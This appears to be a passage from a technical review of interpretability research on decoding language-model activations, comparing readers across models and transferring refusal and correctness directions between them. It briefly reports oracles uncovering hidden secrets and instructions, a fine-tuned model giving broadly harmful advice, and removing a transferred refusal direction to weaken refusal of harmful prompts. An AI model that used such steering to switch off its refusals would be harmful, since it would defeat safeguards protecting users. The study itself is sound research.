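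DoLa seems to fail because it relies on the right answer's probability rising gradually across layers relative to the wrong ones. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the right and wrong answers both had low probabilities until they rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an early one gave little information about which was right. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, where the logit lens showed nearly all the probability on a single token in the early layers. A researcher who studied only that model might conclude that language models settle on a token almost at once.

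The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples with a vector. Suppose a model is given five pairs such as "hot, cold" and then a new word, and it correctly produces the antonym. A task vector is an activation saved from such a run. The researchers patch it into a run that contains the new word but no examples, replacing the activation there. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module. The researchers add this vector to the existing activation. If either vector captures the task, the model should produce antonyms without examples.

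Da Silva and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They compared each result with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. This correction is sensible because a model that can't translate into German won't do so with a vector either. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of that accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
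|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the second row is a generous estimate, because the researchers counted only the best result from many settings. For a 32-layer model, they tried eight numbers of attention heads, eight strengths and 32 layers, or 2,048 settings. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked. The number of heads needed also varied. According to the original work, GPT-J needs about ten, but Mistral 7B v0.3 needed 128 before a function vector for capitals had any effect, and results kept improving up to 512.

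Some of the variation followed a pattern. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Post-training improved the results with function vectors on average and worsened them with task vectors. But Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern when they compared architectural features such as the numbers of layers and heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary size. Architecture may still matter, since the models also differed in data and training, and the researchers say they lacked the resources for controlled experiments.

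Task vectors provide indirect evidence about decoded text. A task vector is patched from one prompt into another, much as in a Patchscope, but the second prompt does not ask for a description. If this patch works in one model and fails in a similar one, a Patchscope's success on four models is only weak evidence that it will work on a fifth.

### Activation oracles for different models

Training the reading model might make the results more uniform across models, because it can learn to adjust to the peculiarities of its own activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each of four models. When they compared training mixtures on twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture was best in ten and within the margin of error in the other two. The benefit was much larger on some tests with Qwen3 8B than on the tests of hidden secrets with Gemma and Llama.

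The scores themselves are harder to compare. On the biographical test, oracles for Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B scored about 14%, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. The two groups differed in much more than the source model:

- For the open models, Karvonen and colleagues trained small additional matrices and left the original weights alone, while for Haiku they retrained all the weights.
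- The open models' oracles learned from activations at three depths, and Haiku's learned from one middle layer.
- For the open models, the vector from the source model was added to the placeholder's activation after the second layer. For Haiku it replaced the activation after the first.
- Haiku's oracle had a different prompt format, and it learned to predict only earlier text, while the others also learned to predict later text.

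Haiku's oracle was also unusually sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Changing the rate sometimes improved its yes-or-no answers but worsened its open ones, or the reverse. It did rather badly on the classification tests, which use yes-or-no questions, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the rate they chose. A ranking of the four models could therefore depend on one training setting and on the form of the questions. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that Haiku may have absorbed the biographies differently, in which case its activations would contain more to find.

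The tests of hidden secrets can't be used to compare models either, because the taboo and gender tests used only Gemma and the test of hidden instructions used only Llama.

The same fine-tuning can produce source models that behave differently. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same three kinds of bad advice, mixed with ordinary chat. Only the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful answers to unrelated questions at a substantial rate, 18%. An oracle could have correctly described that model as generally malicious and the corresponding Gemma model as giving bad advice only about money.

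### Other architectures and random seeds

All the models so far are transformers, which can attend to every earlier token. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three established methods to Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of recurrent network, which instead pass a fixed-size summary from each token to the next. The methods were the tuned lens, steering with a vector added to the activations, and probes for knowledge that a model has learned to misreport. Most of these methods also worked on the recurrent networks.

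This result is somewhat relevant to decoded text, because the tuned lens, like the logit lens, is a very simple Patchscope. But it doesn't show that a recurrent network could write a description of Diana from a patched activation, because the patch would have to influence everything the network wrote afterwards through the summary alone. Placeholder contamination should still occur, since the layers below the patch would already have put the letter "x" into their own summaries.

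Mamba is also useful for a more controlled test than comparing Llama with Falcon. Its developers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter version on the Pile, with the same tokenizer as Pythia and about as much text. Running the same Patchscope on that model and on the Pythia model of the same size would compare two models that differ in architecture and little else.

Comparing models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the training data, shows the effect of the weights alone. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five such GPT-2 models and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the others. Decoded text could still be similar across these models, because different sets of neurons can carry the same information. Running Patchscopes on models that differ only in seed would show how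 much the text varies when the design and training data stay the same. If accuracy ranged from 40% to 52% across five seeds, the seed alone could explain an eight-point gap between Llama and Qwen.

### Making outputs comparable

Several of the differences above could come from how researchers chose the layer, the token or the questions. A comparison first has to establish which layers correspond. Using the same layer number is rarely right when models have different depths, so researchers usually use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they took activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each model. Relative depth works well for the two LLaMA 2 models in the table above, but the steering results show that the best layer can differ a great deal between models, so it is better treated as a starting point. It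 is safer to choose each model's layer on one set of examples and score it on another.

A model can extract information from an activation and still fail to follow the prompt. At layer 2, LLaMA 2 7B responded to the Bojack claim by complaining that "Jackman" was not a valid name. The output counted as invalid because it wasn't a list of facts, although it showed that the model had recovered fragments of the name. A base model such as Pythia, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, may fail differently. An input-only baseline helps separate the two abilities by measuring how well each model answers from ordinary text. If one model answers 80% of the questions from text and 40% from activations, and another answers 50% and 35%, the first has the higher decoded score, but the second loses much less when working from activations.

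The last token of a name depends on the tokenizer. At layer 1, Vicuna described "Paris Hilton" as a type of pasta, apparently because the last token was only "ton" and the model continued it as something like "rigatoni". At the same layer, Pythia described "Titanic" as Apple's cloud storage service, apparently based on no more than the final "c". Neither output shows how the model represents celebrities or ships. A fair comparison should use names that every tokenizer treats the same way, or at least report the results for split and unsplit names separately. Limiting answers to 20 tokens creates a similar problem, because 20 tokens hold more text in some models than in others.

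A model also can't put into words what it never learned. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore kept only the facts that the model under study could produce when asked normally. This works for studying one model, but in a comparison it tests each model on a different set of facts. Suppose model A knows 900 facts, model B knows 500 of them, and both decode 80% of those 500. If A decodes only half of its other 400 facts, which are more obscure, its total is 600 out of 900, or 67%. B scores 80% and seems better at decoding, though the two do equally well on the facts they share. A comparison should therefore include only facts that all the models know.

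Free descriptions raise the further question of how to tell whether two texts agree. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mainly used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. At layer 3, Vicuna described Queen Victoria as "Queen of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Ireland from 1837 to 1901". At layer 10 it wrote "19th century British queen who ruled from 1837-1901". The two descriptions agree completely, but they have only four words in common, "queen", "from" and the two dates. With 14 words in one and 9 in the other, the score is

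$$\frac{2 \times 4}{14 + 9} \approx 0.35$$

If we replace the dates in the first description with 1702 and 1714, the start and end of Queen Anne's reign, 12 of the 14 words still match. The score is therefore 0.86, even though the description now fits the wrong queen.

Scores based on meaning handle paraphrases better than scores based on word overlap. Sentence-BERT, for example, converts each text into a vector and measures how close the vectors are. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found the same trends with Sentence-BERT as with word overlap, including the better results for the smaller Pythia, so wording alone probably doesn't explain that result. But a measure of overall meaning can overlook a wrong date. Asking for particular facts and checking them one at a time is a better way to compare models.

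### The any-layer rule

Checking particular facts still leaves the number of attempts. As noted earlier, Ghandeharioun and colleagues' rule for attributes, which accepts a right answer at any target layer, favours deeper models. If each layer has an independent probability $p$ of producing the right word by accident, the probability of at least one lucky hit in $L$ layers is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p = 0.03$, a 32-layer model gets 62% of the questions right by chance, without decoding anything, and an 80-layer model gets 91%. If the 32-layer model can decode half of the facts and gets 62% of the rest right by chance, it scores 81%, which is still lower than the score of the 80-layer model that decodes none.

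Real layers aren't independent, which makes the problem smaller. In the experiment with Robin and the Joker, Falcon produced the same list at every layer from 13 to 17, so those five layers count as one attempt. If the text changed only every fourth layer, the 32-layer model would have 8 attempts and a 22% chance of a lucky hit. The 80-layer model would still have a large advantage, with 20 attempts and a 46% chance.

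Success is even easier under this rule when the source layer can vary too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues allowed this in a test of two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, which gives 1,600 pairs of source and target layers, and success with any pair counted. The Patchscope got 50% of the 46 questions right, compared with 20% for an ordinary prompt and 36% for one that asked the model to think step by step, each of which had one attempt. If the 1,600 attempts were independent, a 1 in 2,000 chance of success per pair would give an expected score of 55%.

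Fixing one layer per model in advance removes the advantage. Researchers who want to keep the any-layer rule can instead patch in activations from unrelated subjects and count how often the right answer appears by chance. For example, a model asked about the currency of New Zealand might write "dollar" at some layer after receiving an activation from a text about Japan. The model's score on the real activations should be compared with the rate of such chance answers.

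## Whether one model can read another model's activations

In most of the experiments so far, each model read its own activations or those of a close relative. Changing the reading model while keeping the source model fixed shows how much the decoded text depends on the match between the two models. But failures are then harder to interpret, because the cause may be a bad map from the source model's activations to the reading model's.

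### Within one family

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested their fitted maps by having Vicuna 13B read activations from Vicuna 7B. They first repeated the next-token test with the repetition prompt. Vicuna 13B did best on this test when the source and target layers corresponded, and patches into its early layers were the most effective.

They then had both models describe the 200 popular and 200 obscure subjects from the earlier experiment. With Vicuna 7B as the source, the 13B model's descriptions generally matched Wikipedia better than the 7B model's, for both popular and obscure subjects. Using the larger reading model helped less in the Pythia family, where the smaller model had already given better descriptions than the larger one.

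A fitted map preserves enough of the activation for a larger model from the same family to identify who or what it is about. The improvement doesn't show that the larger model extracted more information from the activation, because the score compares the text with Wikipedia, not with what Vicuna 7B has learned. Suppose the activation identifies an obscure footballer, and only the 13B model has learned which club he played for. Naming the club makes the description of the footballer more accurate, but it misrepresents what Vicuna 7B has learned about him.

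### From Llama to Ministral

Millicent Li and colleagues believe they were the first to evaluate reading across model families. They took activations from Llama 3.1 8B and had Ministral 8B read them, using the six factual tasks from their input-only comparison. For the Patchscope, they fitted a linear map with a constant term between the two models. For LIT, they trained Ministral directly on Llama's activations.

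| Task | Patchscope, Llama reads | Patchscope, Ministral reads | LIT, Llama reads | LIT, Ministral reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Company behind a product | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

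The Patchscope columns provide little evidence about reading across families, because Llama could hardly read even its own activations this way. Llama averaged 0.12 and Ministral 0.08. Each activation went from layer 15 into the first layer only, so the any-layer rule no longer helped.

The LIT scores do drop sharply when Ministral reads Llama's activations. (The scores for Llama reading itself appear to be averages over layers 1 to 15, although the paper describes them as layer 15 alone. This makes little difference, since the layer 15 scores range from 0.30 to 0.83.) A lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, because Ministral averaged 0.68 when it saw the fragments as text. Ministral can also do the reading task, since it averaged 0.61 with LIT on its own activations.

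The remaining possibility is the conversion. Without a separate map, the LIT training had to teach Ministral to use Llama's coordinates and to answer questions about them at the same time. But the score of 0.00 on currencies is surprisingly low even for a reader that learned nothing from the activations, since answering "dollar" every time would presumably have been right occasionally. The training may have failed in some more basic way. Millicent Li and colleagues conclude that reading across families needs more work. They tested only one pair of models in one direction, so their result doesn't show that it is impossible.

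### One source model and several readers

In a broader comparison, Belinda Li and colleagues trained several models to describe directions in the residual stream of a single source model, Llama 3.1 8B. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and expresses each activation as a combination of a few of them. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

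Each reader received a feature in place of a token at its input layer, with a question about what the feature responds to. The researchers trained it on existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of such features, and tested it on 1,550 features it had not seen. They also tested it on two kinds of vector absent from the training data: full activations, and differences between the activations for paired prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

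A language model judged how well the descriptions of unseen features agreed with the existing ones. The other vectors had no existing descriptions, so the researchers measured whether a description predicts where its vector responds. For a vector $v$ from layer $\ell$ and a text $x$, the score of a description $E$ is the correlation across token positions $t$:

$$\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h_{\ell,t}(x),\, v\rangle,\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)$$

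The first term is the vector's actual response at each token, and the second is the response that another language model predicts from the description alone. If the description is "city names" and the vector responds strongly to cities and weakly to everything else, the two rise and fall together and the score is close to 1. The table multiplies all scores by 100.

| Reader | Unseen features (judge) | Full activations (correlation) | Activation differences (correlation) |
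|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the source model | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

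The last two rows are baselines. One finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its description. The other is SelfIE, which is much like a Patchscope and patches the vector into the source model without any training. The researchers tried it at five strengths and kept the best result.

On unseen features, Qwen scored only about six points below the source model, Llama. On full activations, it scored less than half as high as Llama and worse than both baselines. Qwen had apparently learned to convert the kind of vectors it saw in training, but this conversion didn't extend to full activations. Llama didn't need to convert its own activations, so its training carried over much better.

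Llama also needed less training than Qwen. With 1,024 features per layer, under 1% of the full set, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance on four measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own lower final performance.

Some scores on unseen features are too low for reasons unrelated to the reader. The researchers examined 100 of the source model's descriptions that the judge had scored at zero, and just over a quarter were clear errors by the reader. Many of the others disagreed with an existing description that was vague or wrong. These flawed descriptions affect every reader's scores, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between Llama and Qwen.

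### Whether matching coordinates explain the advantage

Belinda Li and colleagues take these results as evidence for their Privileged Access Hypothesis. The advantage could mean that the model draws on some special access to its own computation, or only that the vectors are already in the coordinates its later layers use.

The most informative case is Llama 3 8B, which did as well as the source model, Llama 3.1 8B, on all three tests. The two models have the same architecture and very similar training, and their activations on the same text have a similarity of 96.6%. That would be very surprising if they had started from different random weights, so one was probably developed from the other. Llama 3 can read Llama 3.1's activations without access to its computation because the two models share the same coordinates. Shared coordinates would also explain why the activation oracles of Karvonen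 and colleagues could read fine-tuned copies of Gemma without a map.

Someone defending special access could reply that the two Llamas are so alike that access to one amounts to access to the other. The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama are harder to explain this way. In one version, its map started from random values and was trained on the feature descriptions along with the rest of the reader. In the other, the researchers first fitted the map on web text to predict the 70B model's activations from the 8B model's. Fitting the map first did not give the larger model special access to the smaller one, but it raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

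Part of that gain may come from fitting the map on vectors similar to those in the test on full activations, because the text for both came from the same web collection. The larger model also scored well below the source model's 49.7. The map may have lost information, or the source model may have some other advantage.

The researchers fitted no such map for Qwen, so it is unknown how much of its deficit a better conversion would remove. They found that the readers whose activations were most similar to the source model's generally gave the best descriptions. Qwen's similarity was only 0.1%, but this measure compares the two models' vectors without first converting them, so it would be close to zero even for a copy of Llama whose whole residual stream had been rotated. The correlation therefore fits the coordinate explanation quite well but provides little evidence about whether Qwen and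 Llama represent different things.

The results with Gemma 2 9B as the source model complicate both explanations. Gemma scored 43.5 on its own unseen features, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on them. A model with special access to itself, or a perfect match in coordinates, should not score almost 14 points below a slightly altered copy. Belinda Li and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gave the copy abilities that outweighed the small mismatch. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5 on the same features, barely more than the 32.4 from copying the nearest description.

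Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by applying one fixed random rotation to all of Llama's vectors before giving them to Llama itself, and training it in the usual way. The vectors would contain the same information in unfamiliar coordinates. If familiar coordinates account for the advantage, Llama should do about as badly as Qwen. If Llama still did much better, it would have to be using something else about itself.

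### Adapters for several source models

If the main obstacle is that models use different coordinates, a good enough converter should let another model read the activations almost as well as the source model can. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. The method uses a trained network, called an adapter, to turn one activation from the source model into a series of vectors that the reading model processes like tokens at the start of its prompt.

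Training has two stages. In the first, the reading model stays frozen while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the source text up to the position of the activation. In the second, the adapter and a small set of weights added to the reading model are trained together to answer questions about the text, such as what a person's profession was or what the passage is about. The first stage uses 469,000 examples and the second uses 950,000 questions, all from texts of at most 64 tokens.

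With Llama 3.1 8B as the source model, a reader built on Llama had a ROUGE-L score of 0.286, and one built on Qwen3 4B scored 0.274. Llama did slightly better on factual questions (0.295 against 0.265), while Qwen was very slightly better at summarising the gist. Qwen came this close with half as many parameters, so Ministral's collapse on Llama's activations doesn't reflect a general barrier between model families. Both scores are low, however, and wrong answers can score well on word overlap, as the Queen Victoria example showed.

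The adapter also does much more than change coordinates. The default version has about 241 million trainable parameters, while a linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen3 4B's would need only about 10 million. Each layer of each source model also needs its own adapter. The result shows that another model can recover the information with enough training, but it doesn't show that the two models represent it in similar ways.

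All the questions concern the source text, and the first stage trains the adapter to reproduce that text, so the reading-model view also predicts success here. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* presents the method as a way to find what can be recovered from an activation, not as an explanation of the model's computation. A harder test would be to have a Qwen reader with an adapter name the secret word of a fine-tuned Gemma, since the word can't be inferred from the text alone.

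The word "universal" in the title refers to reusing one reading model for many source models. In the main version, the researchers repeat both training stages for every source model. In the other version, they train the reading model's added weights with one source model, freeze them, and train only a new adapter for the next. They tested this second version with Qwen3 4B as the reading model, using Llama as the first source and Qwen3 4B as the next. The reading model scored 0.260, compared with 0.254 for one trained on Qwen's activations from the start.

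This suggests that much of what the reading model learns about answering questions from activations applies to more than one source model. The adapter still has to learn a new conversion for each one. Neither version trains one reader on several source models at once, so the results don't show whether such a reader could handle a new model without a new adapter.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

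Coordinates can't explain everything that Belinda Li and colleagues found. In a second task, they had readers predict the outcome of activation patching. The source model receives a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", along with a list of possible answers. The researchers replace the activation at one token, across a block of layers, with an activation from the run on "Rome is the capital of". The reader receives the original prompt, the replacement vector and its location, and has to predict whether the source model's answer changes and what the answer will be.

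They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to do this for themselves and for each other. They also trained each model to predict its own results without seeing the replacement vector. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

| Source model | Predicts itself | Predicts itself without the vector | Other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
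| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

Each model predicted itself better without the vector than the other model predicted it with the vector. More than half of Qwen's advantage, and about half of Llama's, remained without a vector to read or coordinates to match. The other model's score without the vector is missing. An unfamiliar vector might have worsened that model's predictions and exaggerated the gap.

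The choice of examples can explain the rest. The researchers chose them so that the patch left the answer unchanged in about half. In those cases, the correct prediction is the source model's usual answer to the prompt. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen is likely to produce the same answer when given the same prompt, whereas Llama has to learn from examples how Qwen usually answers.

The third task involves no activations. The source model receives a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the reader predicts what the source model would answer without the hint. Qwen was entirely correct about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama was correct about Qwen 58.1% of the time. With Llama as the source model, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%, even though Qwen was the stronger reader overall.

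A copy of the source model can do well by answering the question without the hint. This advantage comes from having the same weights, so it counts as special access in a loose sense. But anyone who can run the source model could get the same information by deleting the hint and asking again. The information isn't privileged under the definition that Millicent Li and colleagues use, because someone can learn it from the model's inputs and outputs.

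### Explanations written without activations

Later studies of self-explanation resemble the hint task more than a Patchscope. One model explains or predicts another's behaviour in ordinary text, and no activations pass between them. Mismatched coordinates therefore can't put the other model at a disadvantage. These studies test whether a model has information about its own behaviour that another model lacks, and the two most relevant ones have conflicting results.

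Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small advantage. They asked models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. A second model then predicted how the first would answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. The researchers measured how much the explanation helped:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

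Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the second model's accuracy with or without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors and the score is 0.33.

In all five model families tested, a model's own explanation helped more than one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. Some of it could come from models consulting the reasoning they wrote before answering, but the Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and their advantage was still statistically significant.

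In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no advantage to training a model on its own behaviour rather than another model's. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a behaviour of the source model, such as a particular error about a piece of code. One copy of each model learned from 23,944 examples about itself, and a separate copy learned from the same number about the other model. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new cases per source model, the copy trained on another model's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and had no such training, did about as well as the four trained copies.

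This is close to the hint task of Belinda Li and colleagues and uses the same two models, but the result is the opposite. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues are not sure why. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, since an earlier study with other models also didn't find it in a hint task. They also suggest that a model may have to learn the source model's general habits before self-knowledge can help, which would take more data when the questions are so varied.

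The readers also had different information. In the newer study, they saw the source model's full response and had to predict only whether it would change. In the hint task, they saw the question and the hint but not the source model's answer. Sharing the source model's weights helps a reader less when it can already see how that model behaved.

Neither study is direct evidence about the gap between Llama and Qwen on full activations. A model could predict its own behaviour no better than another model does and still describe its own vectors much better, because its later layers already work in the same coordinates as those vectors. Likewise, the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found doesn't show that a model can describe its own activations any better than another model could if given a good mapping of those activations into its own.

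## Whether a direction found in one model works in another

The experiments on reading across models measured transfer by the text the second model wrote, so a failure could come from the activation, the conversion or the writing. Transferring a single direction removes writing as a possible cause, because the test is only whether the direction has the same effect in the receiving model as in the original.

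### From two averages to a carried direction

A common way to find a direction is to run a model on two groups of prompts, average the activations in each group and subtract:

$$\delta = \bar x_A - \bar x_B$$

If group A consists of harmful requests and group B of harmless ones, the subject and wording of individual requests largely average out, so $\delta$ mainly captures what distinguishes the groups. Adding $\delta$ to a chat model's activations can make the model refuse a harmless request, such as one to name three jobs in computer programming. The direction can also serve as a probe, because activations far along $\delta$ resemble group A and those far in the opposite direction resemble group B.

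To fit the map that carries the direction across, Armstrong and colleagues use ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the least-squares fit described earlier:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_s \lVert W x_s + b - y_s\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here $x_s$ and $y_s$ are the source and receiving models' activations on prompt $s$. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights, which would otherwise let the map fit noise. The carried direction is $W\delta$, rescaled to a standard length. Labels are needed only to define $\delta$ in the source model, not to fit the map.

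### Eleven models and 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues tested 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as a source for the other ten, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

Their refusal direction came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it to the receiving model's activations, halfway through the network in all but one model, and counted how many of 64 other harmless prompts the model refused. They built a correctness direction from 50 multiple-choice questions by subtracting the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They took the receiving model's answer to be the option whose activation lay furthest along the transferred direction, and tested this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA. Their third tool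 was a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

For refusal and correctness they report recovery,

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_{\text{none}}}{E_{\text{native}} - E_{\text{none}}}$$

where $E$ is the refusal rate or the accuracy with the carried direction, with the receiving model's own ("native") direction, or with neither. If a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts normally, 82% with its own direction and 42% with a carried one, recovery is 40/80, or 50%. The ratio means little if the native direction hardly works, so the researchers left out receiving models where it didn't. That left ten for refusal, nine for ARC and all 11 for TruthfulQA.

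| Data used to fit the map | Added refusal (recovery) | ARC (recovery) | TruthfulQA (recovery) | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts of the tool's own kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
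| Control: random source direction, carried by the first map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| Control: random direction in the receiving model | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The receiving models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, so the carried probe matched them once the map's data included some reviews. The values for ARC are large and negative because $E_{\text{none}}$ is the model's ordinary accuracy there, and choosing answers at random is much less accurate.

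In the two controls, a random push of the same size didn't make the models refuse, and neither did an arbitrary source direction carried through the map. So neither the size of the push nor the map alone explains the refusals. Removing the carried directions from the receiving model's activations also reduced its refusal of harmful prompts, though less consistently.

With the extra prompts, recovery of refusal was 102% both within and across families. The direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% of refusal in the 70-billion-parameter one, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough on average, although the worst of 500 such runs recovered only 44%. ARC was an exception, because the two smallest source models transferred it much less reliably than the others.

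### What the extra prompts contribute

The 102% for refusal is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. The map's data included the receiving model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If the source model's activations separate the two groups along some line, a regression with a constant term will map the source's average activation for each group to roughly the receiving model's average for that group, apart from a small effect of the penalty. The difference between the two mapped averages is then close to the receiving model's own refusal direction, even if the models have little else in common.

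Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that transferring the refusal direction saved no labelling, since a direction built in the receiving model from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%. They still take the transfer as evidence that the two models' refusal mechanisms correspond. The 54% result is better evidence, because the data for that map included no collection of harmful requests. A useful control would transfer the direction from a base model that has never learned to refuse. If recovery stayed near 100%, the source model's refusal mechanism could not be the explanation.

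The correctness results are less open to this objection. For ARC, the extra prompts were the answer options to 200 questions, not labelled as right or wrong. The researchers also looked for a correctness direction using only the receiving model's activations on these options, taking the line along which they varied most. This recovered −14% on ARC, compared with 88% for the carried direction. The information about which answers were right came from the source model's labels, and it matched something in the receiving model's activations. On TruthfulQA the unlabelled method already recovered 86%, so the carried direction's 98% is weaker evidence that the direction transfers.

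### Coverage

The map trained on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the ARC effect, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. This appears to be because the correctness direction is computed from activations after a question and a proposed answer, while the map's training data contained only questions. Armstrong and colleagues call the relevant property coverage, which is how much of a carried direction lies in directions along which the map's training data vary.

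It follows from how ridge regression works. Take a single coordinate, measured from its average, and suppose the receiving model's value is always $a$ times the source model's value $x$. With $s = \sum x^2$ over the training prompts, the regression chooses the weight $w$ that minimises

$$s\,(w-a)^2 + \lambda w^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = a\,\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

The weight is nearly right if the prompts vary enough along this coordinate to make $s$ much larger than $\lambda$. If they don't vary along it, $s$ is zero and the map discards the coordinate, even though the true relation between the models is simple.

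With many coordinates, one can choose axes along which the training data are uncorrelated, and the same formula holds on each axis. The coverage score is the length of what survives, divided by the original length:

$$c = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\delta_i\,\dfrac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}}$$

Suppose $\delta = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the penalty is 1. In the first set of training data, the squared sums are 99 on the first axis and 0 on the second. The fitted map keeps 99/100 of the first component and none of the second, so the direction becomes $(2.97, 0)$ and $c = 2.97/5 \approx 0.59$. A second set has squared sums of 99 and 9. Its map also keeps 9/10 of the second component, so the direction becomes $(2.97, 3.6)$, with length 4.67 and $c \approx 0.93$. If both models used the same coordinates, the first map would send the direction to a line 53 degrees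 from the correct one, and the second would be off by less than 3 degrees. A modest amount of variation along the axes the direction uses is enough, which fits the finding that 32 prompts sufficed for refusal.

Computing $c$ requires no labels from the receiving model. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models correspond linearly, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried and native directions satisfies

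$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on how the correspondence stretches the direction, which can matter a great deal. In the first data set, where $c \approx 0.59$, if the receiving model represents the first coordinate ten times more strongly than the source model does, the correct direction is $(30, 4)$ and the carried one is $(29.7, 0)$, an error of about 8 degrees. If the receiving model instead represents the second coordinate ten times more strongly, the correct direction is $(3, 40)$ and the error is 86 degrees, even though coverage is the same.

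This may be why the score didn't help in choosing between pairs of models. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, the score's correlation with refusal recovery across pairs was −0.05. A better measure for this purpose was how much the receiving model's next-token predictions changed when the researchers patched whole mapped activations into it. Picking the source that changed them least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%.

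Coverage was much more useful for comparing training data. Across more than 16,000 runs, its rank correlation with recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and both correctness tests, and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with $c$ of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But no single threshold works for every tool. With the ordinary questions, coverage was similar for the TruthfulQA direction (0.64) and the ARC direction (0.58), but recovery was 77% for TruthfulQA and 16% for ARC.

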